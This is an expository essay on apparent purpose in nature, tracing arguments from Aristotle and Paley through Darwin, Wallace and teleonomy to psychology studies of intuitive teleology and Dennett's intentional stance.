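# Apparent purpose in complex systems, and whether nature can be modelled as a designer

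## Purpose, design and natural selection

Many things seem to have a purpose. An eye seems to be for seeing and a watch for telling the time. A thermostat behaves as though it were aiming at a temperature, and a chess program as though it wanted to win. Philosophers call an explanation *teleological* (from the Greek *telos*, "end") when it accounts for a thing by the purpose it serves. Since antiquity they have argued over whether natural things, as well as man-made ones, should be explained this way. Since Darwin, biologists have been part of the argument too, because they still describe what hearts and feathers are for while denying that anyone intended them.

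### One eye and one watch

A thing looks designed, roughly, when its parts have the right shapes and positions to produce a result that no part could produce alone, and when most small changes to the arrangement would spoil that result. Both a mechanical watch and an eye fit this description. In the watch, a spring drives a train of wheels, an escapement lets the train advance in equal steps, and the hands turn at a rate that matches the day. In the eye, the cornea and lens focus light on the retina, and the iris narrows the pupil when the light is strong.

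People who say that a complex system appears to have a purpose often make further claims. They may say that a mind designed the system, that it has a purpose of its own, independent of what anybody wants from it, or that it is useful to model it as intentional. Modelling it as intentional means predicting what it will do by attributing goals and beliefs to it, a method that the philosopher Daniel Dennett developed into a theory.

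Being designed, having a purpose of one's own, and being predictable from assumed goals are separate properties. A watch had a designer, but its purpose seems to come from the people who make and wear watches, and nobody predicts how its hands will move by asking what it wants. The eye had no designer on the modern account, and philosophers still dispute whether seeing is literally its purpose. A chess program had human designers, and an opponent does well to assume that it will protect its queen because it "wants" to win, but this leaves open whether it wants anything. Many people argue badly about purpose by proving that something has one of these properties and then assuming that it has another.

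*Intentionally* and *intentionality* are easily confused. A person does something *intentionally* when she does it on purpose. *Intentionality* is the philosophers' term for aboutness, the property a thought, sentence or map has when it is about something, such as Paris. A map of Paris has intentionality, though it does nothing on purpose. If a man thinking of Paris accidentally knocks over a cup, his thought has intentionality, but he has not knocked the cup over intentionally. The two ideas are related because someone who acts on purpose has a goal in mind, and having a goal in mind means having a thought about some state of affairs.

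The most common teleological word in biology is *function*. William Harvey wrote in 1616 that the chief function of the heart is to pump blood through the arteries, and biologists now say similar things about feathers and genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists requirements that most philosophers now place on an account of function. It should explain something, and it should distinguish functions from accidental benefits, such as the nose's usefulness for holding up spectacles. It should also allow for malfunction, since on most accounts a heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping.

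A function need not be a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because goals belong to activities and antlers are not an activity. Even when a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two can differ. Okasha corrects the biology of an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which some plankton rise and sink each day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant. An experimenter with a lamp can show that the plankton are responding to light. But the behaviour probably spread because of a benefit that goes along with light level, such as safety from predators. In that case, its function is to avoid predators, even though its goal is to keep the light constant.

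### Purpose in nature before Darwin

Two ancient accounts of natural purpose have lasted. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman shapes the world after eternal models, so living things are in effect artefacts whose purposes come from outside them. Aristotle placed the purpose inside the organism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his teleology, unlike Plato's, does not depend on a mind.

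In the *Physics*, Aristotle defends purpose in nature by first stating the case against it. Rain falls because vapour cools and turns to water, and the corn grows as a result, but the rain need not fall in order to make the corn grow. Front teeth might likewise come up sharp and back teeth broad by necessity, and their usefulness might be a coincidence. Empedocles had imagined something similar, in which creatures were put together by chance, some of them oxen with human faces, and the well-assembled ones survived while the others perished. Aristotle replied that teeth come up in this way always or nearly always, and that coincidences do not happen so regularly. If a thing must come about either by coincidence or for an end, he concluded, then teeth come about for an end.

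Aristotle did not think that purpose in nature required anyone to plan it. Spiders and swallows build without deliberating. He argued that skilled work does not require deliberation either, and that if the art of shipbuilding were in the timber, the timber would grow into ships by nature. He preferred to compare nature to a doctor who treats himself.

Aristotle's argument from regularity works well against Empedocles, who proposed a form of selection but had no account of heredity. The survival of some well-made animals in the past does not explain why their descendants' teeth grow the same way every time. But Aristotle is wrong to allow only coincidence or purpose as explanations. If offspring resemble their parents and selection continues in every generation, each animal's teeth grow regularly because it inherits them, and the lineage has such teeth because they were useful to its earlier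 members.

In 1802 the English clergyman William Paley revived the idea of an outside designer with the most famous version of the argument from design. A man who finds a stone on a heath may suppose that it has always been there, but if he finds a watch he will infer a watchmaker, because its parts are shaped and adjusted to produce a motion that tells the hour. Paley argued that the eye shows at least as much contrivance as the watch, so it too had a maker. He thought the inference would hold even if the man had never seen anyone make a watch, or if this one kept poor time. He thought it would also hold if the watch could build other watches. That ability would explain where the next watch came from, he argued, but not why any of them is fit to tell the time, and it would only raise the man's opinion of the original maker.

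David Hume, who died in 1776, made the best-known objections before Paley wrote *Natural Theology or Evidences of the Existence and Attributes of the Deity*. He thought the comparison between the world and a human artefact was too loose to support much, because we have seen people build houses but have never seen anyone build a world. He also asked why human manufacture should be the model, when animals and plants produce order by generation without planning it. Counterbalance's *18th and 19th Centuries* paraphrases him as suggesting that one might as well infer a cosmic womb. Even if the inference worked, it would not establish the single perfect being that its supporters wanted, since a fine ship may be the work of a dull carpenter who copied others, after many bungled trials over many years.

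Hume's objection that the resemblance is loose is serious if Paley was arguing that the eye resembles a watch and therefore also had a maker. But Paley can also be read as arguing that design explains the eye better than chance does, since such an arrangement would be astonishing if it came about by chance and unsurprising if someone designed it. A weak resemblance hardly matters to that argument, and answering it requires a better explanation. Hume had parts of one in his discussions of biological reproduction and of ships improved by trial and error, but he did not put them together.

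### How natural selection produces the look of design

Charles Darwin explained how natural selection could produce apparent design in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). His theory has only a few parts, which can be illustrated with an eye at an early stage of its evolution.

In a population of animals with flat patches of light-sensitive cells, some individuals may have a patch that sits in a slight hollow. The rim shades part of the patch, which gives the animal some information about where the light comes from. Offspring tend to inherit the hollow. Animals that have it avoid slightly more predators and, on average, leave slightly more offspring than their neighbours. Biologists call this expected reproductive success, relative to competitors, *fitness*. Over generations the hollow becomes common, and new variations arise among animals that already have it, such as a deeper pit, a narrower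 opening or a clear film across the gap, so each round of selection builds on the last.

A small advantage can make a rare variant almost universal if it lasts. If carriers of a variant leave 1 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, and offspring take after their parents, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers is multiplied by 1.01 each generation. A variant that starts in one animal in a thousand will be in 999 in a thousand after about 1,400 generations, the number of multiplications needed to turn a ratio of 1 to 999 into 999 to 1. This calculation does not include chance, which removes most new variants, even beneficial ones, while they are still rare.

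Paley assumed that his self-copying watch would make faithful copies, and faithful copying does not explain fitness for a task. Copying can explain it if there are small heritable errors, some of which affect how many copies follow. No step in this process depends on the future or needs anyone to compare designs.

The immediate objection to natural selection was that it seemed improbable. In the 1860s the French philosopher Paul Janet argued that the chances were almost infinite against the right variation turning up each time conditions changed. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had reached the idea of natural selection independently of Darwin, discussed this objection in a letter to Darwin on 2 July 1866. He criticised Darwin for writing as if useful variations were rare accidents, and argued that every part of every species varies all the time and that favourable variations are "always ready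 when wanted". Darwin replied on 5 July, agreeing that he had said too much about favourable variations. But he thought Wallace went too far the other way, because if every part varied so freely, one would not expect organisms to reach the same end by such different means.

Plentiful variation does not fully explain the eye, because a whole eye is far too unlikely to arise from one variation. Variations must also accumulate, and the best-known illustration of this is in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), by the biologist Richard Dawkins.

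### The 28-character phrase

Dawkins took a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters counting spaces. Each character can be one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28, or about 1.2 × 10^40, possible strings. A computer that typed a billion random strings a second would need, on average, tens of trillions of times the present age of the universe to produce the line.

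His second program also began with a random string. It made many copies, with a small chance of error in each character, picked the copy that "however slightly, most resembles the target phrase", and bred the next batch from that one. Three runs reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations. With other numbers of copies and error rates, it commonly takes between a few dozen and a few hundred.

A simplified version of the game shows why the gap is so vast. Let every correct character stay fixed, and redraw every wrong one at random in each round. Any given position then takes 27 rounds on average to come right, and all 28 positions are being searched at the same time, so the whole phrase is finished when the slowest of them is, which takes about 105 rounds on average. Blind guessing has to get all 28 right in a single draw, and so the 27s multiply. (Dawkins's own program did not fix correct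 characters. They could mutate like any others, but with many copies to choose from, the best copy seldom lost ground.)

The example is wrong about evolution in one important respect, because evolution has no fixed target. The program scores each string by its distance from a phrase the programmer chose beforehand, so it can select gibberish just because half the letters match. Natural selection favours half an eye only if it helps the animal leave more offspring in its current environment, regardless of whether it could lead to a whole eye. Dallas Willard, in his critical reading *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker*, notes that Dawkins himself recognises that a distant ideal guides selection in the program but not in nature.

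The phrase example shows arithmetically that keeping partial successes turns a hopeless search into a short one. Calculations of the odds against an eye are therefore wrong if they assume that its parts had to come together at once. The example cannot show that a chain of useful intermediates leads to any particular organ. Biologists have to establish that for each organ, using fossils and living species with simpler versions.

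### Nature as a chooser

Darwin named natural selection by analogy with the selection practised by breeders, such as pigeon fanciers. Some readers objected that "selection" implies conscious choice in the animals that change, or that it could not apply to plants, which have no will. Darwin replied in the *Origin* from the third edition of 1861 onward (the editions can be compared at Darwin Online). He conceded that "natural selection", taken literally, is a misnomer (a "false term", from 1869). But he pointed out that chemists speak of the elective affinities of the elements, though an acid does not elect the base it combines with, and that writers say gravity rules the planets. He considered such expressions almost necessary for brevity. By Nature he meant "only the aggregate action and product of many natural laws".

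In a later edition of *Origin of Species*, Darwin still personifies nature. He asks permission to personify the survival of the fittest, then calls Nature "she" and writes that she cares nothing for appearances except where they are useful to a living being.

Wallace thought Darwin's language misled readers. In a letter of July 1866, he cited a recent journal article that charged Darwin with failing to see that selection needs the constant watching of an intelligent chooser, and a review of Janet's book that made much the same point. He blamed the term "natural selection", the constant comparison with human breeders, and the phrases in which Nature selects or prefers. He wanted Darwin to adopt Herbert Spencer's "survival of the fittest", which he called a plain statement of the facts. He considered "natural selection" an inaccurate metaphor, because nature exterminates the worst variations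 more than it picks out special ones. He also pointed out that Darwin used the term sometimes for the preservation of favourable variations and sometimes for the change that this preservation brings about.

Darwin called the charge of ambiguity against "natural selection" unanswerable, but he kept the term. He wrote that Spencer's "survival of the fittest" could not serve as a noun that governs a verb, that he still saw some advantage in linking natural to artificial selection, and that "natural selection" was already widely used at home and abroad. As a compromise, he added Spencer's phrase to the heading of chapter four and at thirteen places in the text of the fifth edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1869). According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, Wallace went through his own copy of the first edition, crossing out "natural selection" and pencilling in "survival of the fittest".

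Neither Wallace nor Darwin fully solved the problem. Readers have often taken "survival of the fittest" to mean survival of the strongest, and the phrase leaves out reproduction, without which changes cannot accumulate. Wallace's own sample correction still described Nature as tending her creatures, and he admitted that he was very apt to personify her himself. Darwin's comparison with gravity is less reassuring than he made it sound. Nobody is tempted to infer a ruler from a sentence about gravity ruling the planets, whereas "selection" replaces a designer as the explanation of things that look designed. Some later writers have gone further than Darwin and deliberately described natural selection as an agent with reasons.

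### Teleonomy

Darwin's readers disagreed about what he had done to the idea of purpose in nature. In 1874 the botanist Asa Gray praised him for bringing natural science back to teleology, and Darwin wrote to say that the remark especially pleased him. The biologist Michael Ghiselin later credited him with getting rid of teleology. Each description is partly right, because the theory removed any need for a purpose imposed from outside but also gave biologists a respectable way to ask what a part is good for. As Francisco Ayala wrote in 1970, the *Origin* brought the problem of design fully into natural science.

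Even so, purpose remained an embarrassing word in biology. Early in the twentieth century the embryologist Hans Driesch still explained development by a vital principle he called entelechy, and mechanistic biologists wanted nothing to do with it. They also worried that teleological explanation runs causation backwards. If a turtle comes ashore *in order to* lay eggs, a later event seems to explain an earlier one. Some therefore preferred to write only that the turtle came ashore and laid its eggs.

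Colin Pittendrigh, a biologist who worked on daily rhythms, thought this scruple rested on a confusion. One can describe a system as directed towards an end without holding that the future end causes what the system does now. In 1958 he proposed the adjective *teleonomic* for end-directed systems described in this way. Wehbe, Lewtas and Shackelford (2021) quote a passage in which he sought to make clear that recognising end-directedness carries no commitment to "Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle". An efficient cause is one that brings its effect about, and the phrase is unfair to Aristotle, who had distinguished ends from efficient causes.

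Part of the inspiration came from engineering. In 1943 Norbert Wiener and two colleagues argued that goal-directed behaviour, in both animals and machines, is controlled by negative feedback. The system detects how far it is from some state and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature and a mammal with body temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, feedback explains how an organism keeps to its goal, while natural selection explains why organisms that can do this exist. Evolution itself is not teleonomic on this view, because a population is not organised in a way that steers it towards a state.

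Use of the term "teleonomy" spread in the 1960s, and its meaning broadened. George Williams used it for the study of adaptation, and Jacques Monod for a property of all living things. Ernst Mayr defined it more narrowly. In his mature view, as Okasha reports it, an evolved program guides a teleonomic process to an endpoint, where the process stops. The program exists before the process starts, so the cause precedes its effect. Examples include a salmon's return to its native stream and a bacterium's movement towards oxygen. Mayr reserved "purposive" for behaviour in which an animal mentally represents its goal and acts to attain it, which he thought was common among mammals and birds.

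## Why complex arrangements look intended

Paley's argument begins from an impression most people share, that some arrangements look intended. Since the 1940s psychologists have studied this impression by varying what people see and recording when they begin to talk of goals, makers or purposes. Different features lead people to different conclusions. A thing that moves in certain ways seems to have goals of its own. An orderly arrangement suggests that somebody arranged it, and a shape that suits a task suggests that it exists for that task.

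### Moving shapes

In the best-known demonstration, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed women undergraduates a film of moving cardboard shapes that lasted about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts like a door. Heider and Simmel asked a first group of 34 to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 of the group told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

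The experimenters told a second group of 36 viewers to treat the shapes as people. Of these, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive or something close to it, and 33 said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. Half thought that two men were fighting over a woman. Because of the instruction, these answers are no evidence that viewers see shapes as people unprompted, but they do show how closely viewers agree about each shape's character.

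Heider and Simmel traced these interpretations to particular movements. When the large triangle moves up to the small one and stops on contact, and the small one immediately moves off in the same direction, viewers see the large triangle hit the small one. If the film is run backwards, they see the small triangle hit the large one. The shapes also move on their own, but the door moves only when a shape is touching it, so viewers always see a shape pushing the door. When one shape moves behind another without touching it, the movement is ambiguous, and viewers use the rest of the story to decide whether it is a chase. Heider and Simmel compared this to seeing two animals run in file through long grass, where an observer would assume that a dog behind a rabbit was chasing it but that a small rabbit behind a big one was following it.

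Even simple moving shapes can appear to have intentions. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes a display in which a red circle hits a green one and makes it move, and neither looks alive. If the green circle moves away just before the collision, viewers see the red circle as wanting to catch it and the green one as wanting to escape.

The 1944 result has held up. *"Apparent Behavior" Revisited* (1973) supported the original descriptions with ratings on adjective scales. But *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many later researchers went on using the original film, so much of this work depends on one piece of animation. The film is also an odd example of a mistake, because viewers were wrong to think the triangles wanted anything, but the experimenters had planned the movements. They moved the the triangles a little at a time between exposures,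 and their own list of scenes includes a fight and a chase. They used such words because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow.

Very young babies respond to some of the same cues. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* describes an experiment in which Watson hung a toy above the cribs of two-month-olds and made it react to their head movements. The babies moved their heads more and began to coo and smile at the toy. Babies whose toy moved independently of them did not move their heads more or begin to coo and smile at it.

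The outcome of a movement can also affect whether we see an agent behind it. According to *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, six-month-olds who watched a mechanical claw block an agent's goal afterwards treated the claw as an agent. Infants who saw it help, or saw it open or close a box with nothing at stake, did not. This is clearly a mistake, since doing harm does not make a claw an agent. Adults similarly tend to blame somebody when things go very badly.

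### Order

A still arrangement of objects can also suggest an agent if it is orderly. In *Early understandings of the link between agents and order*, Newman, Keil and colleagues (2010) measured how long infants looked at events in which an agent or an inanimate object seemed to have ordered or disordered a group of objects, since infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect. By 12 months, infants linked agents with order and inanimate objects with disorder, whereas seven-month-olds showed no consistent difference. Another experiment compared a human hand with a mechanical claw, and infants again seemed to expect the claw to create disorder.

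Preschool children showed the same expectation. In Yale Scientific, Newman gives the example of a neat stack of rocks, which anyone who found it would assume somebody had made.

Adults who see ordered objects stop inferring that an agent arranged them if they know of a physical process that would have sorted them anyway. For instance, the sea grades the pebbles of Chesil Beach in southern England by size along its whole length, and a visitor might look for a person who sorted them unless they knew that waves can do this. The phrase "cognitive compulsion", from the subtitle of *Order, Order Everywhere, and Only an Agent to Think* (Keil and Newman, 2015), is therefore too strong a description of how adults infer agents. Darwin's theory should likewise weaken the inference from eyes to a designer, but only for people who understand it well enough to see that it explains eyes.

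### Complexity and fit

Complexity alone does not make a thing look intended. A thunderstorm has an enormous number of interacting parts, and an exact description of it would be extremely long. The same is true of a field of sand dunes, if the description includes the position of each grain. Yet few people who look at either ask what it is for. A mousetrap is much simpler, with a wooden base, a spring, a bar, a catch and some bait, but its purpose is obvious to anybody who has seen it work.

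A mousetrap seems to have a purpose because its structure suits a particular result. The spring is strong enough to drive the bar, the bar falls where the mouse's neck will be, and moving the catch by a centimetre would stop the trap from working. Order alone does not suggest a purpose in this way. A row of pebbles on a windowsill looks like somebody arranged it, even if nobody can think of a reason for it.

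When an arrangement fits a task, complexity makes the fit look more intended. A hollow in a stone can hold rainwater, but one hollow could easily be an accident. In an eye, many parts suit the same task, so coincidence is much harder to believe.

Liquin and Lombrozo's *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* (2018) reports five experiments, with 852 participants, on how much the fit between a structure and its function affects people's evaluation of explanations that appeal to purpose. In one, 161 adults compared explanations of traits in invented animals. For example, some read that a "yugren" had large paws for balancing on rocky ground (a good fit), and others read that the paws were for detecting nearby predators (a poor fit). Participants who read about functions then rated each fit on a seven-point scale.

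The better participants thought a trait fit its function, the more they liked the explanation. Fit predicted their preferences better than five other ratings did, including how good the trait was to have and how much the function mattered for survival. Participants gave the ratings after choosing, so they might have been justifying what they had already picked. But when Liquin and Lombrozo shuffled the ratings among participants who had judged the same trait and function, other people's ratings still predicted the choices, which would not happen if each person had simply invented a rating to match their own choice.

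Liquin and Lombrozo did not compare fit with complexity, so the case against complexity rests on examples such as the mousetrap and the storm. They do explain why it is sensible to rely on fit. A good fit seldom comes about by accident, and wings suit flying because selection favoured wings that flew well. Fit can still mislead people. Earthworm tunnels aerate soil well, but worms dig to find food and get out of the sun. Fit can also be hard to see where the purpose is real, as when a peacock fans its feathers to attract a mate.

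### Purpose under time pressure

Children see purpose in more things than most educated adults do. In experiments by the psychologist Deborah Kelemen, they preferred explanations based on purpose, such as rocks being pointy so that animals will not sit on them. Kelemen (1999) tried to change this preference by first describing the physical process that forms such things, but only the fourth graders, aged about nine or ten, showed any shift. Kelemen calls the tendency to see purpose this widely *promiscuous teleology*, because it extends purpose beyond artefacts and the parts of animals to rocks, clouds and mountains.

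People may learn to overrule the tendency to see purpose in nature rather than grow out of it. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The human function compunction*, tested this by asking adults to judge whether sentences were correct explanations, either at their own pace or under one of two time limits. Those under a limit accepted more scientifically unwarranted purpose explanations, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". They made no more mistakes than the others on control sentences, which included false physical explanations, such as the claim that hills form because floodwater freezes.

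Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, repeated the test on people whose work involves rejecting such explanations. The hurried participants had 3.2 seconds for each sentence. Physical scientists, too, accepted more unwarranted purpose explanations when they had to hurry. So did a group of humanities academics, who according to The Psychologist accepted fewer than college students and no more than the scientists. Long education of any kind seems to help, then, and scientific training adds nothing measurable. (The comparison was between existing groups, so it is also possible that the people who become academics were less inclined to such explanations beforehand.)

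Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, found that Romani adults in Romania who had little schooling commonly explained non-living nature in terms of purpose. The philosophers De Smedt and De Cruz note that this tendency is also stronger in patients with Alzheimer's disease. The tendency also interferes with learning about evolution. Kelemen (2012) reviews many studies in which students, even after instruction, believed that organisms have their traits because the traits help them survive, as though usefulness could produce a trait without variation or inheritance.

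However, a hurried person may simply guess more, which could produce part of the effect. Guessing pulls answers towards half "true" and half "false", so someone who normally rejects nearly all purpose explanations will accept more of them when she guesses, even if she has no hidden bias. The control sentences are therefore important, but the evidence from them is mixed.

In their last experiment, Liquin and Lombrozo gave 171 adults 100 sentences based on those of Kelemen, Rottman and Seston. Thirty were unwarranted purpose explanations, and the hurried group had 4.2 seconds to judge each sentence. Hurrying again made people more likely to accept the unwarranted explanations, multiplying the odds by about 1.7. But errors on the control sentences also rose, from 10 to 20 per cent, and the statistical analysis found no sign that hurrying reduced accuracy more for purpose explanations than for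 the other sentences. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that their online participants had less practice and fewer breaks, and may have been rushing even without a time limit.

The participants often accepted unwarranted purpose explanations even when they were not hurrying. Overall they accepted 52 per cent, close to the 47 per cent that Kelemen, Rottman and Seston had found among ordinary adults. They were more likely to accept explanations with higher fit ratings. Each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 2.1 without a time limit and 1.6 with one, and the pattern held for both living and non-living things. If judging fit were a quick first reaction that people later corrected, fit should have mattered more under time pressure, but it mattered less. Either judging fit takes some effort, or hurrying made all the answers noisier.

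### Belief in a maker

Kelemen suggests that people who see purpose everywhere are *intuitive theists*, who at some level take nature to be the work of an agent. But a person can accept that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe without thinking that anybody arranged it.

*Teleological reasoning about nature* (2013), by the psychologists ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, argues that statements about what natural things are for may express an appreciation of how living things relate to their surroundings. Water is for drinking from a deer's point of view and for living in from a fish's, and both are true statements about ecology. The paper also raises two objections to the theory that people are biased towards seeing design in nature. Infants already distinguish natural things from artefacts, so it would be strange for schoolchildren to confuse them. And if people need Western science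 to overcome the bias, it is hard to explain how indigenous people without that schooling understand their environments so well.

The objection works against the sentence experiments, because "so that" can describe a benefit as easily as a plan, but it has less force against a question about whether something was made on purpose. Järnefelt, Canfield and Kelemen (2015), in *The divided mind of a disbeliever*, showed people photographs and asked whether "any being purposefully made the thing in the picture". Forty of the photographs showed natural things, including a giraffe, a maple tree, a mountain and a hurricane. Hurried participants had 865 milliseconds to answer. Other participants saw the same photographs but were asked whether a human had made the thing, which gives a good measure of how many "yes" answers come from haste alone.

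The first study recruited 352 adults in the United States and Canada, 127 of them non-religious. The second recruited 148 members of North American atheist and secular organisations, and the third about 150 non-religious Finns, who live in a country where disbelief attracts little notice. The table gives the percentage of natural things for which each group answered "yes".

| Participants | "Any being", no limit | "Any being", hurried | "A human", no limit | "A human", hurried |
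|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious or unsure, US and Canada | 64 | 80 | 13 | 14 |
| Non-religious, US and Canada | 22 | 38 | 7 | 9 |
| Organised atheists, North America | 3 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Non-religious, Finland | 12 | 22 | 3 | 8 |

Guessing does not easily explain the atheists' 13-point rise, because the same time limit raised "yes" answers to the question about humans by only 3 points. The Finnish result is weaker, with rises of 10 and 5 points. The effect of hurrying did not differ between living and non-living things, so participants were not simply thinking of parents when asked about animals such as giraffes.

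Still, only 25 hurried atheists answered the question about any being, and on average they said "yes" to just 16 per cent of the pictures. The standard deviation was 31 points. Since no score can fall below zero, most of them must have said "yes" to very few pictures, and a few of them to a great many. The figures fit a strong tendency in some disbelievers at least as well as a weak one in all of them.

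Some of those few may have had a different maker in mind. Järnefelt and colleagues also asked participants whether they agreed with statements about Nature, such as that it is "a powerful being" and that it responds to the needs of animals. Agreement with these statements predicted "yes" answers in all three studies, while belief in God predicted them only in the first. Among the 138 non-religious participants who rejected every statement of either sort, hurrying still raised "yes" answers by 12 points on the question about any being and by 3 points on the question about humans.

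The relational reading does not explain every case, because some people, when rushed, say that a being made the mountain. But it may well be right about most purpose explanations. Ordinary adults accept around half of the unwarranted ones, while non-religious adults seldom endorse a maker even when rushed. These results come from different people and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people who say what a natural thing is for are not thinking of a maker.

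Studies outside the West help test whether the tendency is universal. Rottman and colleagues (2017) chose China because its religious and philosophical traditions differ so much from Western ones, and Liquin and Lombrozo count their study among those in which people accepted more unwarranted purpose explanations when hurried. But Liquin and Lombrozo also summarise work from a Quechua-speaking region of Peru, where people gave purpose explanations of biological traits and actions less often than Americans, and children gave them less often than adults. Both results are the opposite of what one would expect if everyone started out seeing purpose and schooling then suppressed it. Culture evidently affects how much purpose people see, and in some cases increases it.

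### From the impression to the fact

These experiments do not show that purpose in nature is an illusion, because the ability that leads people to see purpose where there is none also lets them detect it where it exists. People see faces in clouds because they are quick to detect faces, and they use the same ability to recognise a friend. Its overactivity is a reason to be careful with clouds, but not to doubt that the friend's face is real. Similarly, someone who watches two men fight in the street relies on much the same cues as Heider and Simmel's viewers did, but she is right to see intent.

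De Smedt and De Cruz draw on Immanuel Kant, who thought that some illusions persist even after we have seen through them. The moon, for example, still looks larger near the horizon to an astronomer who knows that it is not. The hurried physicists seem to be in a similar position. Kant also held that biologists need the idea of purpose to investigate organisms. He thought they should use it to guide their search for how the parts work together, without claiming to know that anything in nature was designed.

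The experiments could not have settled the matter, because the experimenters had to decide beforehand which explanations were wrong. They marked the sentence about the sun as unwarranted because physics explains the sun's heat without reference to life. Casler and Kelemen, however, treat it as proper to say that ears are for hearing. Most biologists would agree with them, but the experiments presuppose an answer to whether ears are literally for anything.

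## Predicting a complex system by treating it as intentional

A person can predict what a thing will do by treating it as having goals, without first deciding whether it really has any, and then check whether the predictions come true. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*.

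### The procedure

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how to predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. The prediction is that the agent will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes.

Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right. It ought to believe that the cat and the cheese are there, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive, so it will go right. Anyone can make this prediction without knowing about the mouse's brain or its past training.

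Dennett gives rules that limit the predictor's freedom in deciding what a system ought to believe and want. For beliefs, she should start with the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and available from its experience. A man who has spent an hour in a room probably knows who else is there, but not the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers. For a person's desires, she should start with survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and add whatever he believes will help him to get them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually relies on many true ones. For example, a man's false belief that there is a snake on a barstool depends on his true beliefs that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it.

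The predictor also begins by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and lowers her estimate of its rationality when it makes mistakes. If it makes too many, she has to give up the method and look for another.

### One chess move, predicted three ways

Dennett's main example in 1971 was a chess-playing computer. Suppose its opponent leaves a knight undefended as bait. If the computer takes the knight, it will lose a rook three moves later. There are three ways to predict whether it will take the knight.

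The *physical stance* means predicting from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. The predictor would need to know the condition of every relevant component and trace the effects of the opponent's input through the circuits until the machine printed a move. This would work in principle even if the machine were faulty, but there are far too many variables to do it in practice, and Dennett called the attempt "a pointless and herculean labor". People usually take the physical stance towards a computer only when it has an obvious fault, such as being unplugged, because they can then predict that it will not make a move without studying its circuits.

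Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that it will work as designed. To predict the chess computer's move, she needs its program. She might follow the instructions and find that the computer examines every line of play four moves deep, so it will detect the loss of the rook and leave the knight alone. This method is easy with simple machines. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But according to Dennett, the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

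From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes that the computer's design is good as well as intact. She reasons that the computer "wants" to win and to keep its pieces, and that it has information about the whole board. Taking the knight would lose it a rook, so she predicts that it will decline. She can work this out in a few seconds, knowing only the rules and aims of chess and what information the computer has. However, her prediction is less exact, because several moves may look equally good. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90 per cent of the legal moves, which would leave four in a position with 40.

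Now suppose the program looks only two moves ahead. It will take the knight, because it cannot detect that it will then lose the rook. Someone who follows the program will predict this, while someone who assumes good play will get it wrong. If a damaged chip makes the computer misread the board, even following the program won't give the right prediction, and the predictor has to examine the hardware. When predictions conflict, Dennett therefore ranks physical predictions above design predictions, and design predictions above intentional ones. But the more reliable predictions usually take an impossible amount of calculation.

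The choice between the methods is practical, and a person can switch between them without contradiction. She might take the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

Today's best chess programs beat every human player, so a human opponent often cannot find the best move and so cannot predict what the program will play. Dennett recognised this limit, which arises because the method depends on the predictor's ability to work out what is rational. But the opponent can still predict with great confidence that the program will win.

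Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) found in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* that Dennett uses the design stance in two ways. In the *teleological design stance*, the predictor assumes only that a thing's parts have functions that serve some purpose. In the *intentional designer stance*, she also assumes that a rational designer gave them those functions, which means taking the intentional stance towards the designer. The difference matters for living things because a doctor can use the teleological stance to predict that a healthy iris will narrow the pupil in bright light. She knows what irises do and can make the prediction without supposing that anybody designed them.

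### Complexity and organisation

Dennett concluded from the chess computer that a physical system can be "so complex, and yet so organized" that we find it convenient, and even necessary for prediction, to treat it as if it had beliefs and desires. The system's complexity makes the physical and design stances impractical, but its organisation makes the intentional predictions come true, because its parts work together in a way that suits some goal across many circumstances.

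A thunderstorm is complex but not organised around a goal, so crediting it with one doesn't help forecasters predict it. A traveller who wanted to reach the coast would look for a pass if mountains stood in the way and turn back if she overshot, but a storm would do these things only by accident. Since nobody can trace all the storm's molecules, forecasters simplify the physics instead, for example by averaging temperature and pressure over large blocks of air.

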